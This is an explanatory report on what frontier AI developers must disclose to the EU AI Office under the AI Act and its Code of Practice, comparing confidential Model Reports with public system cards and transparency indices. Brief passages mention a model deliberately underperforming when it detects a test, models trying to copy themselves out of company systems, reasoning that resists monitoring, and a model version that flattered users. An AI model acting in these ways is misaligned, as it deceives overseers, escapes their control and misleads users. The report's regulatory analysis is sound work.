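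Some omissions limit what rights holders can do with a summary. Common Crawl is released in dated editions, but most companies do not say which they used, so a publisher cannot check whether its pages were in the data. By August, AIAL had found no company that named the websites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries did not help establish whether it had. The researchers also noted that xAI did not mention child sexual abuse material in its section on removing illegal content.

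Mondaq reported that in August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training-data summaries nor joined its informal talks.

### How much the documents reveal about a model's abilities

The public training-data summary is almost useless for judging how advanced a model is. Maynard compared 11 summaries and found that six put the amount of training text in the top band. That band has no upper limit, so GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5 shared it with an open model of only three billion parameters.

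An official with a completed Model Documentation Form would know far more. Parameters, data and computing power together show a model's scale, and the AI Office could compare them across companies. It could see, for instance, that one company had used five times as much computing power as a rival.

Scale is still only indirect evidence of ability, and the form has no field for test results. The Act requires further documentation, including evaluation results, for models with systemic risk, but the Code covers this in its Safety and Security chapter. An official with only the form would know how a company built its model, but not whether the model could find flaws in software or help somebody make a weapon. A public system card would reveal more about these abilities.

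Distillation makes the numbers even less reliable, because a small model trained on a larger model's outputs can be very capable. The field for earlier models covers only those that the company modified or fine-tuned, so it may leave out the larger model. An official might find that model in the entry on synthetic data, where the company describes the models that generated the data, but would have to know to look there.

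Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing a dataset's contents does not make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasoning behind it stay hidden. This criticism applies more to the public summary than to the form, which requires companies to explain their reasoning. The AI Office can therefore request some of the information Orr finds missing, though only in a few hundred words and without the company's internal records.

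The documentation is also limited by timing, because a signatory needs to have it ready only when it places the model on the market. If a laboratory is still testing a stronger model, the form for its current product doesn't have to describe that model. At most, the unreleased model might appear as a source of synthetic training data, as unnamed internal models do in OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra.

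## Safety frameworks and risk reports for the most advanced models

For models with systemic risk, the AI Office has other sources of information besides the technical documentation. The Act requires every provider of such a model to notify the Commission. Signatories of the Code have also promised to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which covers all of a company's models, and a Model Report on each one. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, written by working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, sets out what these two documents must contain and when they are due.

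### The calendar for one model

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a company plans its first training run of more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and that on 1 September it puts the finished model on the EU market. The table gives the latest date for each step.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Company notifies the Commission | Two weeks after it knows that the model will cross the threshold | 15 March 2027 |
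| Company approves its Framework | Four weeks after the notice, and at least two weeks before release | 12 April 2027 |
| AI Office receives the Framework | Five business days after approval | 19 April 2027 |
| AI Office receives the Model Report | Day of release | 1 September 2027 |
| AI Office receives the full report, if the company may delay it | 15 business days after release | 22 September 2027 |
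| Company updates the report | Six months after the last version | 1 March 2028 |

A company that already has a Framework only needs to keep it up to date. The release date means the date of release in the EU, so a company that launches a model in the United States first can wait to file its Model Report until it releases the model in the EU.

Between the notice in March and the release in September, the company owes the AI Office no document about this model. It must keep testing the model at trigger points it has chosen, such as a certain amount of training compute. These tests can be light and automated, and the company keeps the results until it writes the Model Report. The European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, so officials may hear more in conversation, but on no fixed schedule.

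The company can also file the Model Report and then release the model the same day, without waiting for an answer. Officials who disagree with its reasoning would have to act after Europeans had started using the model.

### The notice to the Commission

The notice contains little beyond the compute estimate. The company need not describe what it expects the model to be able to do.

A company that disputes the classification has to disclose much more. The European Commission says the company should include actual or forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, which predict a model's performance from the size of its training run. The Commission also strongly advises the company to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and expected use of tools. Officials may therefore learn more in advance about a borderline model than about one whose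 developer accepts the classification.

If the Commission accepts such an argument, the heavier duties end then. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must show the company a draft of its decision and hear its reply.

The guidelines allow a company to give a compute estimate that it believes is accurate within 30 per cent. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, could actually use 1.04 × 10^25, just above it. The guidelines therefore say that companies below the threshold should track their compute throughout the model's life and send a notice if the total crosses the threshold. Further training after release could also push a model over.

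A company that never sends the notice breaks the Act, not just a voluntary promise, and the Commission may then fine it and designate the model on its own initiative. This matters most for Meta, because the notice is the only one of the three documents it has to send. The Commission says it expects "proactive reporting" from every provider of a model with systemic risk, including those outside the Code, but it has set no format or deadline for companies like Meta.

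Early notice is meant to let the AI Office anticipate new models and start talking to their developers before release, according to recital 112 of the Act, which DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces on its website. The recital describes this as especially important for open-source models, because the rules may be harder to enforce once anyone can download the model. If Meta published the weights of Muse Wonder, for instance, officials could not recall the copies.

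The notice may be losing some of its value as a warning. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. When only a handful of models exceeded 10^25 operations, any notice pointed to a model at the frontier. With dozens of notices, officials have to look at the training compute figures, which are an imperfect guide to ability.

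The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. The public can use it to see which models carry the heavier duties, but not what their developers have reported.

### The Safety and Security Framework

The Framework describes how a company decides whether the risks of its models are acceptable. Its main tool is the risk tier, a level of risk that the company defines mostly by what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a company might set one tier at models that help an amateur write malicious software, and the next at models that can break into a well-defended network on their own. Every tier must be measurable, and there must always be at least one tier that the model has not reached.

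Companies may use other criteria for some risks, but they must set tiers for the four that the Code specifies:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

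For each tier, the Framework outlines the safeguards the company would need once a model reached that tier. The company must also explain which people or teams within it are responsible for these risks, and whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to develop or release a model. An American company that lets US officials influence a release would have to describe that process to the AI Office.

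METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the perspective of an imaginary developer to show what such a document might look like. It draws mainly on the Code and less on SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI. American companies could probably use much of the same text for both, which would make the Framework one of the easier documents for them to provide.

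A company must give the AI Office its Framework, and each update, within five business days of confirming it. Under the Code, a document is "confirmed" once it has received the approvals required by the company's own procedures. The company therefore decides when the five days begin, although it has promised to make necessary updates without undue delay.

At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether it has followed its Framework and whether the Framework is still adequate. The assessment must record and explain every departure from the Framework since the previous assessment. It would be one of the most revealing documents for a regulator, but the measure on notifying the AI Office mentions only the Framework and its updates. If the assessment leads to a change in the Framework, the Office receives a changelog that explains why. Otherwise, the Office may have to ask for the assessment,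 and signatories have promised to keep records of their key decisions for such requests.

### The forecast of the next risk tier

In its Framework, a signatory must also estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will probably have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. This estimate is the closest thing in the Code to a forecast of AI progress. The signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other companies.

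For example, a company whose best model has reached the third of five cyber tiers might expect its first fourth-tier model between March and December 2027, with a 60 per cent chance by September. It might explain that it extrapolated from the test scores of its last three models and assumed no shortage of chips. If the AI Office received that forecast in January, it would have time to prepare for a more dangerous model.

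The forecast concerns when signatories "will have a model" of that kind, not when they will sell it. This suggests that a company should count a model it plans to keep for itself, and that the "existing models" from which it measures include unreleased ones. A company with a fourth-tier model in private testing would then have to forecast when it will have a fifth-tier model, and an official could infer from this that it already has a fourth-tier one.

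A company could argue for a narrower reading because the Code's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research or development before release. But under the Code, companies should interpret its measures in light of their purpose. This favours the broader reading, since a forecast that left out the company's strongest model would be of little use.

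The forecast has other weaknesses:

- Each company writes its own tiers. One with narrow tiers has to forecast small steps, while one with broad tiers may have to forecast only a distant leap. Officials cannot easily combine forecasts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI into a single picture.
- The only fixed interval for reviewing the Framework is 12 months. Signatories must keep its contents up to date in between, but they decide when new evidence justifies a new estimate.
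- A wrong forecast is not a broken promise. The Code's introduction says that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change.

Companies have promised to use their best efforts to keep gathering information relevant to these forecasts while a model is on the market.

### The reasons for release

The Model Report must justify the company's decision to release a particular model. A signatory may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable by its own criteria, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. The report must set out this reasoning in detail and list the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. A company might write that its argument depends on nobody finding a reliable way around its filter for questions about biological weapons. If somebody later found one, the company would have to revise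 the report.

The company must also explain how it decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators or other external actors influenced the decision. The AI Office therefore learns who approved the release and on what grounds, which test scores cannot show.

Other parts of the report describe the model. The company must state how it wants the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should prioritize them, the topics it should refuse to help with, and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation). It must also describe the architecture and training at a high level and explain how the model differs from the company's earlier ones. The AI Office can ask for a more detailed description of the architecture, which signatories must keep for at least ten years after release.

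### Tests and how hard the testers tried

The Model Report must include all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each test, the company explains the tasks, the scoring and, where possible, how people performed on the same tasks. It must also attach at least five randomly chosen examples of test inputs and the model's outputs. If the AI Office asks for more, the company must supply a sufficiently large random sample.

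These examples let officials check the company's interpretation. A low score on a hacking test might mean that the model lacks the skill, but the transcripts might show that it kept running out of time or that a faulty tool stopped it. Five examples per test might not include a rare but dangerous success, so the company must also add any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

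The company must also describe its elicitation, the technical work of drawing out a model's full abilities. Testers can do this by giving the model better tools, more computing time or additional training for the task. If they make little effort, a capable model will look weaker than it is. A model may also deliberately perform badly because it has detected a test, and the Code counts this as a form of deception. The report must compare the fully elicited model's risks to the risks that remain with safeguards in place, and state what access and resources the testers had.

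Even scoring involves judgement. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted refusals as successes on the assumption that the model was able but unwilling. If a model completed 40 of 100 dangerous tasks and refused another 30, it would score 70 under this method instead of 40. This is cautious because it is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it. But a company that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for an identical model.

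Martino Lena argues that the Code lets companies decide what is relevant and how much justification is enough. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where developers make these choices, so that every company has to explain the same ones. Her criticism seems fair for the risk tiers and the reasons for release, where the Code gives companies a lot of discretion. It is less convincing for the tests themselves, because companies must explain their scoring and hand over samples of the raw material.

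### Safeguards and outside evaluators

The company must describe its safeguards against misuse, how well they withstand deliberate attack, and their limitations. It must also describe its protection against theft and name the attackers this protection is meant to stop. These must include criminals or other private groups with resources roughly equal to ten experienced professionals working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million. They must also include insiders, including disgruntled employees and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The Code does not explicitly list foreign governments, though they may fall under the other attackers that a company should expect.

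The company must include in its report any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used no independent evaluators for its model tests, it must justify this under the Code's exceptions. Evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received, which would help officials judge whether the company gave them enough time with the model.

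The European Commission plans to take into account that the market for outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent at first. A Model Report with limited outside testing is therefore unlikely to bring an immediate fine.

### What the report reveals about later models

In its Model Report, the company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. It must explain how future versions and more advanced models may differ in their abilities and behaviour, and which new safeguards it plans.

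Another passage covers how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models. The AI Office could learn from this how much a company relies on AI to build its next models. The Code does not require a particular measurement, so one company might report the share of its software that a model writes, while another might include only a sentence about "engineering support".

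Finally, the report must contain whatever officials need to understand major changes in the overall risks from advanced AI. The Code's examples include newly discovered ways to improve models, much more efficient architectures, and reasoning that has become harder for people to read. The last example already applies to GPT-6 Astra, which is on the market. Martino Lena notes that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, according to OpenAI's public system card. OpenAI should therefore explain this in its Model Report too.

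With these passages and the tier forecast, the AI Office could know more about the coming year than the public does. However, the passages describe plans only in broad terms, and companies do not have to include test results for unfinished models.

### What a company may remove

The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except where redactions are "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". The same exception applies to updates.

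The wording covers more than European law, so an American company could justify a gap in the report by citing a US national security law, such as a ban on sharing certain information about nuclear weapons. But the text only allows removals that a law requires. A request from a US official would not be enough, nor would the company's own view that something is too sensitive to send abroad.

Nor can companies redact information to protect trade secrets, such as a training technique that competitors might profit from. They must instead rely on the Commission's duty to keep the information confidential. Reports from outside evaluators are a partial exception, because companies must include them only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. If an evaluator's contract forbids it to share its findings with third parties, the AI Office might receive only the company's account of them.

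Under the measure on redactions, companies do not have to mark what they have removed or name the law that required it. A careful company would do both, but the AI Office might have to ask. Companies could reduce the problem by running tests on harmless stand-ins for classified material, which is one of the Code's example methods. They could then probably report the results in full.

The Code requires "(unredacted)" access to the Framework and makes no exception for national security. This may cause few difficulties, since the Framework describes general procedures and contains few technical details. If a binding American law forbade a company to share part of the Framework, the company would presumably obey the law rather than the voluntary Code.

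### Late reports and updates

A signatory may send the full Model Report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, it must provide an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for release and any major changes in the overall risks, but not the test results, the description of safeguards or the outside evaluators' reports. Officials could therefore lack most of the evidence for the company's conclusion for about three weeks.

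After release, the company must update the report if something has seriously weakened its case that the risks are acceptable. Possible reasons include new abilities gained through further training, access to new tools, a serious incident or near miss, and better testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results. The company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and send it within five business days of approving it. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must reassess the risks and finish the update before offering the new version to customers.

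This continuing duty matters because people use models in ways testers do not foresee. At the July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

For its most capable models on the market, a company must also update the report every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is no riskier than one whose risks the company has already found acceptable. A company that releases a stronger model every few months may never reach a six-month deadline, because each model will no longer be among its most capable by then. Officials would then receive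 reports on the new models but little further information about older ones that many customers still use.

Companies may combine several models in one report if they cannot explain the risks of one without the others. This could suit a family such as GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells as separate models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The number of reports the AI Office receives may therefore not match the number of products.

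### Models that stay inside the company

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act leaves out models still in research or development. Even so, the Commission expects companies to assess and limit systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run, and signatories have promised to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The Model Report, however, is due only when a model reaches the market.

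What a signatory owes for an unreleased model depends on its plans and on the model's origin:

- *A model in training for release in the EU.* The company sends a notice if it expects to cross the threshold. It does not yet owe a Model Report, even if early tests show dangerous abilities.
- *A finished model that the company holds back.* The Commission has the notice, and the forecast in the Framework may hint at the model's abilities. The Model Report is not due until release. If the company holds a model back because it is too dangerous, the AI Office may therefore receive less about it than about a safer model on sale.
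- *A model used for essential internal work.* Because the guidelines treat such use as placing the model on the market, a company that used a private model to screen every request to its public chatbot would probably owe a Model Report. One that used the model only to help its researchers might not.
- *A stronger private version of a model already on sale.* If both come from the same pre-training run, the Commission considers them one model. The Model Report must describe the versions in use, and the Code defines "use" to include use by the company itself.

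In the last case, the AI Office could learn about a powerful internal system before the public does, because the company would have to update its Model Report if the private version undermined its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. But if the company had built an equally powerful system from a new pre-training run, it could wait until release to report it. The timing depends on how the system was built rather than how dangerous it is, and often only the company knows which case applies.

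The guidelines do not directly address a model that a company trains for its own use and never intends to sell. Their August 2025 deadline concerned models trained "with a view to placing" them on the market. A company could therefore argue that it need not give notice of such a model, unless using it internally brings it under the rules.

### What the AI Office has confirmed receiving

The European Commission has confirmed only in general terms that it has received information from providers. Its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, written before August 2026, mentions providers' duties to notify the Commission of new models and to assess systemic risks alongside the information that the AI Office had received. That information therefore probably included notices or risk documents, but the page does not specify which, and it names no company or model.

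The Commission also states that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and "are implementing" it. A company that fully implemented the Safety and Security chapter would have sent a Framework and a Model Report for each new model with systemic risk. This statement is too general to show that any particular company has done so.

The confirmation therefore does not cover individual models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon or Grok 4.7. If GPT-6 Astra is a new model with systemic risk, its Model Report was due on the day of its EU release, 3 September 2026, or by 24 September with the permitted delay. An update would be due by 3 March 2027 unless one of the exceptions applied.

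The AI Office's silence about a report is weak evidence that a company failed to send it, because the Office has to protect confidential information. The confidentiality rules protect the companies' own information, however, so OpenAI or Anthropic could announce when it filed a report without publishing the contents.

Some evidence suggests that the large companies were slow to cooperate at first. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that an official had described larger providers as hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. In Bertuzzi's account, the official gave the training-data summary as an example and did not single out Frameworks or Model Reports. The remark came more than four months before the Commission could impose fines.

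## How the confidential reports compare with what firms publish

None of the American signatories is known to have published a Model Report. Outsiders can still estimate what a report adds to the public information, because the Code lists what it must contain and the companies publish a lot about the same models. They publish most of this in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

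Anthropic is a demanding test case because it publishes more than most of its rivals. If a Model Report on one of its models would give officials much unpublished information, reports from OpenAI, Google and xAI would probably give them even more.

### Anthropic's public documents on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company treats Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but not to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic assigns a low risk to catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

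The Risk Report is one of two other documents that cover all of Anthropic's models. It discusses safeguards in depth but does not appear with every release, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The public version of the August 2026 Risk Report is redacted.

The other is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how Anthropic assesses and limits systemic risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, states that the company uses this framework to comply with both Californian law and the EU's Code. It is therefore the closest public counterpart to the Safety and Security Framework, although the version filed in Brussels may differ. Anthropic also names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of its models in Europe.

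### The comparison, item by item

The table compares what Anthropic publishes with what the AI Office can expect or request under the Act and the Code. Items marked "AI Office only" are not public, and the AI Office may not have received them either.

| Item | What Anthropic has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No figure | AI Office only |
| Number of parameters | No figure | AI Office only |
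| Energy used in training | No figure | AI Office only |
| Training data | A general description, and the amount in a broad band | Partly public |
| Principles the model should follow | A long "constitution" for its Claude models | Public |
| Main test results | Scores and discussion for each area of risk | Public |
| Random samples of test inputs and outputs | None | AI Office only |
| How hard the testers tried | Which versions they tested, and some of the conditions | Partly public |
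| Safeguards against misuse | The types of safeguard, and some results of attacks on them | Partly public |
| Protection against theft | General statements | Partly public |
| Outside reviews | Summaries and selected findings | Partly public |
| Reasons for release | The conclusions on risk and the main evidence | Partly public |
| Use of the model inside the company | Estimates of how much it speeds up research, and results of monitoring | Partly public |
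| Plans for the next six months | None | AI Office only |
| Forecast of the next risk tier | None in the cards | Probably AI Office only |

Of the 15 items, two are public, seven are partly public, and six are for the AI Office only. For most of the six, the table relies on Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Each card is about 200 pages long, and neither table of contents has an entry for compute, size, energy, random samples or future plans. The training sections give no figures either, though a number could still appear elsewhere in the cards. The tier forecast's classification is less certain because the forecast belongs in the Framework, and Anthropic could have included a version of it in its public Framework.

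The AI Office would receive the six in different ways. It should get the compute figure in the company's notice and the samples and plans in the Model Report. It has to request the technical documentation to get the number of parameters and the energy use.

### The evidence behind the public conclusions

The public record of test results is already strong and includes results unfavorable to the companies. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Opus 5.5 also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. An official would learn little new from reading the same scores in a Model Report.

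Anthropic also publishes changes to its assessments. In July, it rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low. By 1 September, it had raised the rating to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

The public gets less of the evidence behind these conclusions. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it may skip expensive studies for models that do not advance the frontier. It may also say less about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. For example, it treats Opus 5 as able to help with known biological weapons but concedes that it's hard to be fully confident either way. A Model Report must compare the risks of the model with its capabilities fully elicited to the risks that remain after safeguards, so the company has less room to leave the question open there.

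The outside review of Opus 5.5 shows a similar gap. METR (2026) studied whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Its testers had API access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR received no payment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

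METR did not check whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds or assess the model's alignment. A reader of the system card might easily mistake METR's review for a broader endorsement. The AI Office may receive a fuller report, if one exists and METR's agreement with Anthropic allows it.

The redacted Risk Report gives a rough idea of what else officials might see. Anthropic can remove commercially sensitive passages from the public version, but it must keep them in a Model Report if the Code requires the information. Details of its protections against theft are probably an important example, since publishing them could help a thief.

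The Code may also have influenced what Anthropic publishes. The Mythos 5.1 card includes one result measured against a tier of the kind the Code requires. Anthropic reports that a version of the model without safety training scored within the range of its second tier for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets.

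### Whether other companies' cards change the result

Based on the cards of OpenAI, Google and xAI, the six confidential items would probably remain confidential, and more of the information in some partly public items would go only to the AI Office. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already read Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7, called OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" in *GPT 5.5: The System Card* (2026). A shorter card is not necessarily worse, but it leaves more for a Model Report to add.

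In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI admitted that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to Martino Lena, it also relied on the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring. The public therefore knows one of the central reasons for the release, but not how OpenAI would measure a further loss. Officials could reasonably expect to find that measure among the conditions under which OpenAI's case for release no longer holds.

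Google's weakness has been late publication. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a significant delay before Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers questioned the company about its public promises to release them. A Model Report has a fixed deadline, so if a public model card is late, the AI Office could have the evidence before the public does.

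xAI had the weakest public record of the four at the end of 2025, when researchers found that it disclosed nothing about the risks of its flagship model or the steps it took to reduce them. Since it signed the Safety and Security chapter, its Model Reports could add more than anyone else's.

### What independent scorers find missing

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is the most detailed measure of what AI developers disclose. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT check each company's information against 100 indicators and award a point for each one it satisfies. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 41 out of 100. The table shows the American language-model developers.

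| Company | Model scored | Score | Who prepared the company's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | The company |
| WRITER | Palmyra X5 | 72 | The company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | The researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | The company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | The company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | The company |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | The company |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | The researchers |

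*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release and the effects of that use. The first two match the comparison for Opus 5.5, where compute is confidential and the description of the data is general.

The average fell by 17 points in a year, but this overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies that all scored below the average. Changes at individual companies are better evidence of growing secrecy. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. Stanford HAI notes that Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4.

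A company's willingness to take part may also affect its score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies submitted their own reports, while the researchers wrote Anthropic's and xAI's. A company that writes its own report can disclose new information in it. Some of the researchers also have ties to the EU's Code or to the companies. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's authors, helped lead the group that wrote the Code's Transparency chapter. Kevin Klyman, another of the researchers, left for a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and Bommasani reviewed his contributions.

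The scores also cover older models. Most of these companies have since published at least some training-data summaries, and a new California law requires them to disclose more about risk.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, grades AI companies on their safety practices as well as their disclosure. A panel of experts reviews evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. In the institute's late 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

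For one indicator, the institute looked for a published framework for reporting serious incidents and found none at these five companies. It did find that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level, and that Google aimed to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that it had not mitigated. OpenAI said in the survey that it had formal plans for AI safety incidents and could withdraw an update worldwide, as it had done with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The institute's finding does not rule out unpublished internal procedures for reporting to Brussels.

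Neither index measures what companies tell regulators in private. IBM's score of 95 is little guide to confidential risk reporting, because IBM may have no model with systemic risk. Meta's position is more troubling because it scored poorly on public disclosure and has not promised the AI Office any Model Reports, which might supply what it doesn't publish.

### California's publication rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required companies to publish some of the same material since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain to what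 extent third-party evaluators were involved.

| | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published | Filed with the AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Published, with summaries of the risk assessments | Filed with the AI Office, with detailed results and samples |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Summaries sent to a state agency, normally every three months | Covered in the Model Report, which is usually due at release |
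| What a company may remove | Information that would expose trade secrets or threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that the law protects | Only what national security laws require it to remove |

Anthropic published system cards before SB 53, so for Anthropic the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. The law could matter more for Meta. If Meta has trained a model above the Californian threshold, it must publish a framework and risk summaries in the United States. The AI Office could then read these online and get a small part of what Meta declined to promise under the Code.

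But California's law, SB 53, covers a narrower range of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It has no direct equivalent to the Code's category of harmful manipulation, and a company can comply without publishing its compute or its plans for future models.

SB 53 is stricter than the Code in one respect. A company that removes something from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Because SB 53 also requires companies to report on internal use, a California agency could receive a summary of the dangers of an unreleased model months before the AI Office receives its Model Report. These summaries, like the Model Reports, are confidential.

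### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78, the AI Act's main rule on secrecy, requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. In particular, they must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. They may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Articles 53 and 55 extend this protection to the documents companies provide under them.

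The Code also requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Companies may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already found acceptable.

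A system card like Anthropic's probably already satisfies the duty to publish a summary. The duty could be more useful for a company that publishes little, but the company would be the first to judge whether a summary was necessary. The AI Office could disagree, and unlike the public, it can compare the published summary with the full Model Report.

### Requests for the documents under EU law

EU citizens and residents can also use the EU's general law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, to request documents that the Commission holds, including ones it received from companies. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. It must refuse access if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and after a second refusal can go to the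 EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

No request for a Model Report, or Commission decision on such a request, appears to have become public, so how the Commission would apply the law to these reports is untested.

Older cases support both secrecy and disclosure. In disputes over merger files, the Court of Justice has let the Commission presume that disclosure would do harm, without examining each document. But in *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), it upheld the release of a clinical study report because the drug company had not shown specifically how disclosure would hurt it. A Model Report resembles a merger file because a company sends it in confidence to a regulator that may later investigate, but it also resembles a clinical study report because it contains safety evidence about a product that people already use.

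The Commission must release any part of a document that no exception covers. In a Model Report, those would often be the parts the company had already published in its system card. The random samples, security details and plans for new models would be the hardest to obtain. A request for a list of the reports received, with their dates, might be more likely to succeed. The list would show whether OpenAI or Google had filed on time, but would reveal little about their technology.

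### How much the reports add

The argument that the reports add a lot rests on the six confidential items and the details missing from the seven partly public ones. Suppose an official doubts Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5.5 could not help a team develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic argues in the card that the model has several of the weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. A biologist at the AI Office could use random samples from the tests to check whether those weaknesses were real or the testers had used the model badly, while someone who has only the card must trust Anthropic's description.

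The plans and forecasts have a different value because only the company knows what it intends to train and release in the next six months. The public can extrapolate from past scores, but even a perfect account of Opus 5.5 covers only a model that customers already use.

A Model Report contains much underlying material that the public system card lacks, so the table gives little support to the objection that the report largely repeats the card. The conclusions and main scores would probably be the same in both, since a company would be foolish to tell the AI Office one thing and its customers another. The other objection is that the report relies on the company's own definitions.

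The second half is stronger, and Martino Lena's criticism is useful here. She argues that companies present value judgements as technical ones when they decide what counts as safe, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of these decisions, which would let officials compare companies' choices without dictating how to make them.

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show AI doubling the pace of its development for a sustained period. Anthropic chose the measures, the factor of two and the definition of "sustained". The Model Report should explain the measurements more fully, but the Code does not require OpenAI to use the same ones. An official with both companies' reports might still be unable to tell which company was automating its research faster. The compute figures are easier to compare because every company reports them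 in the same unit and to the same precision.

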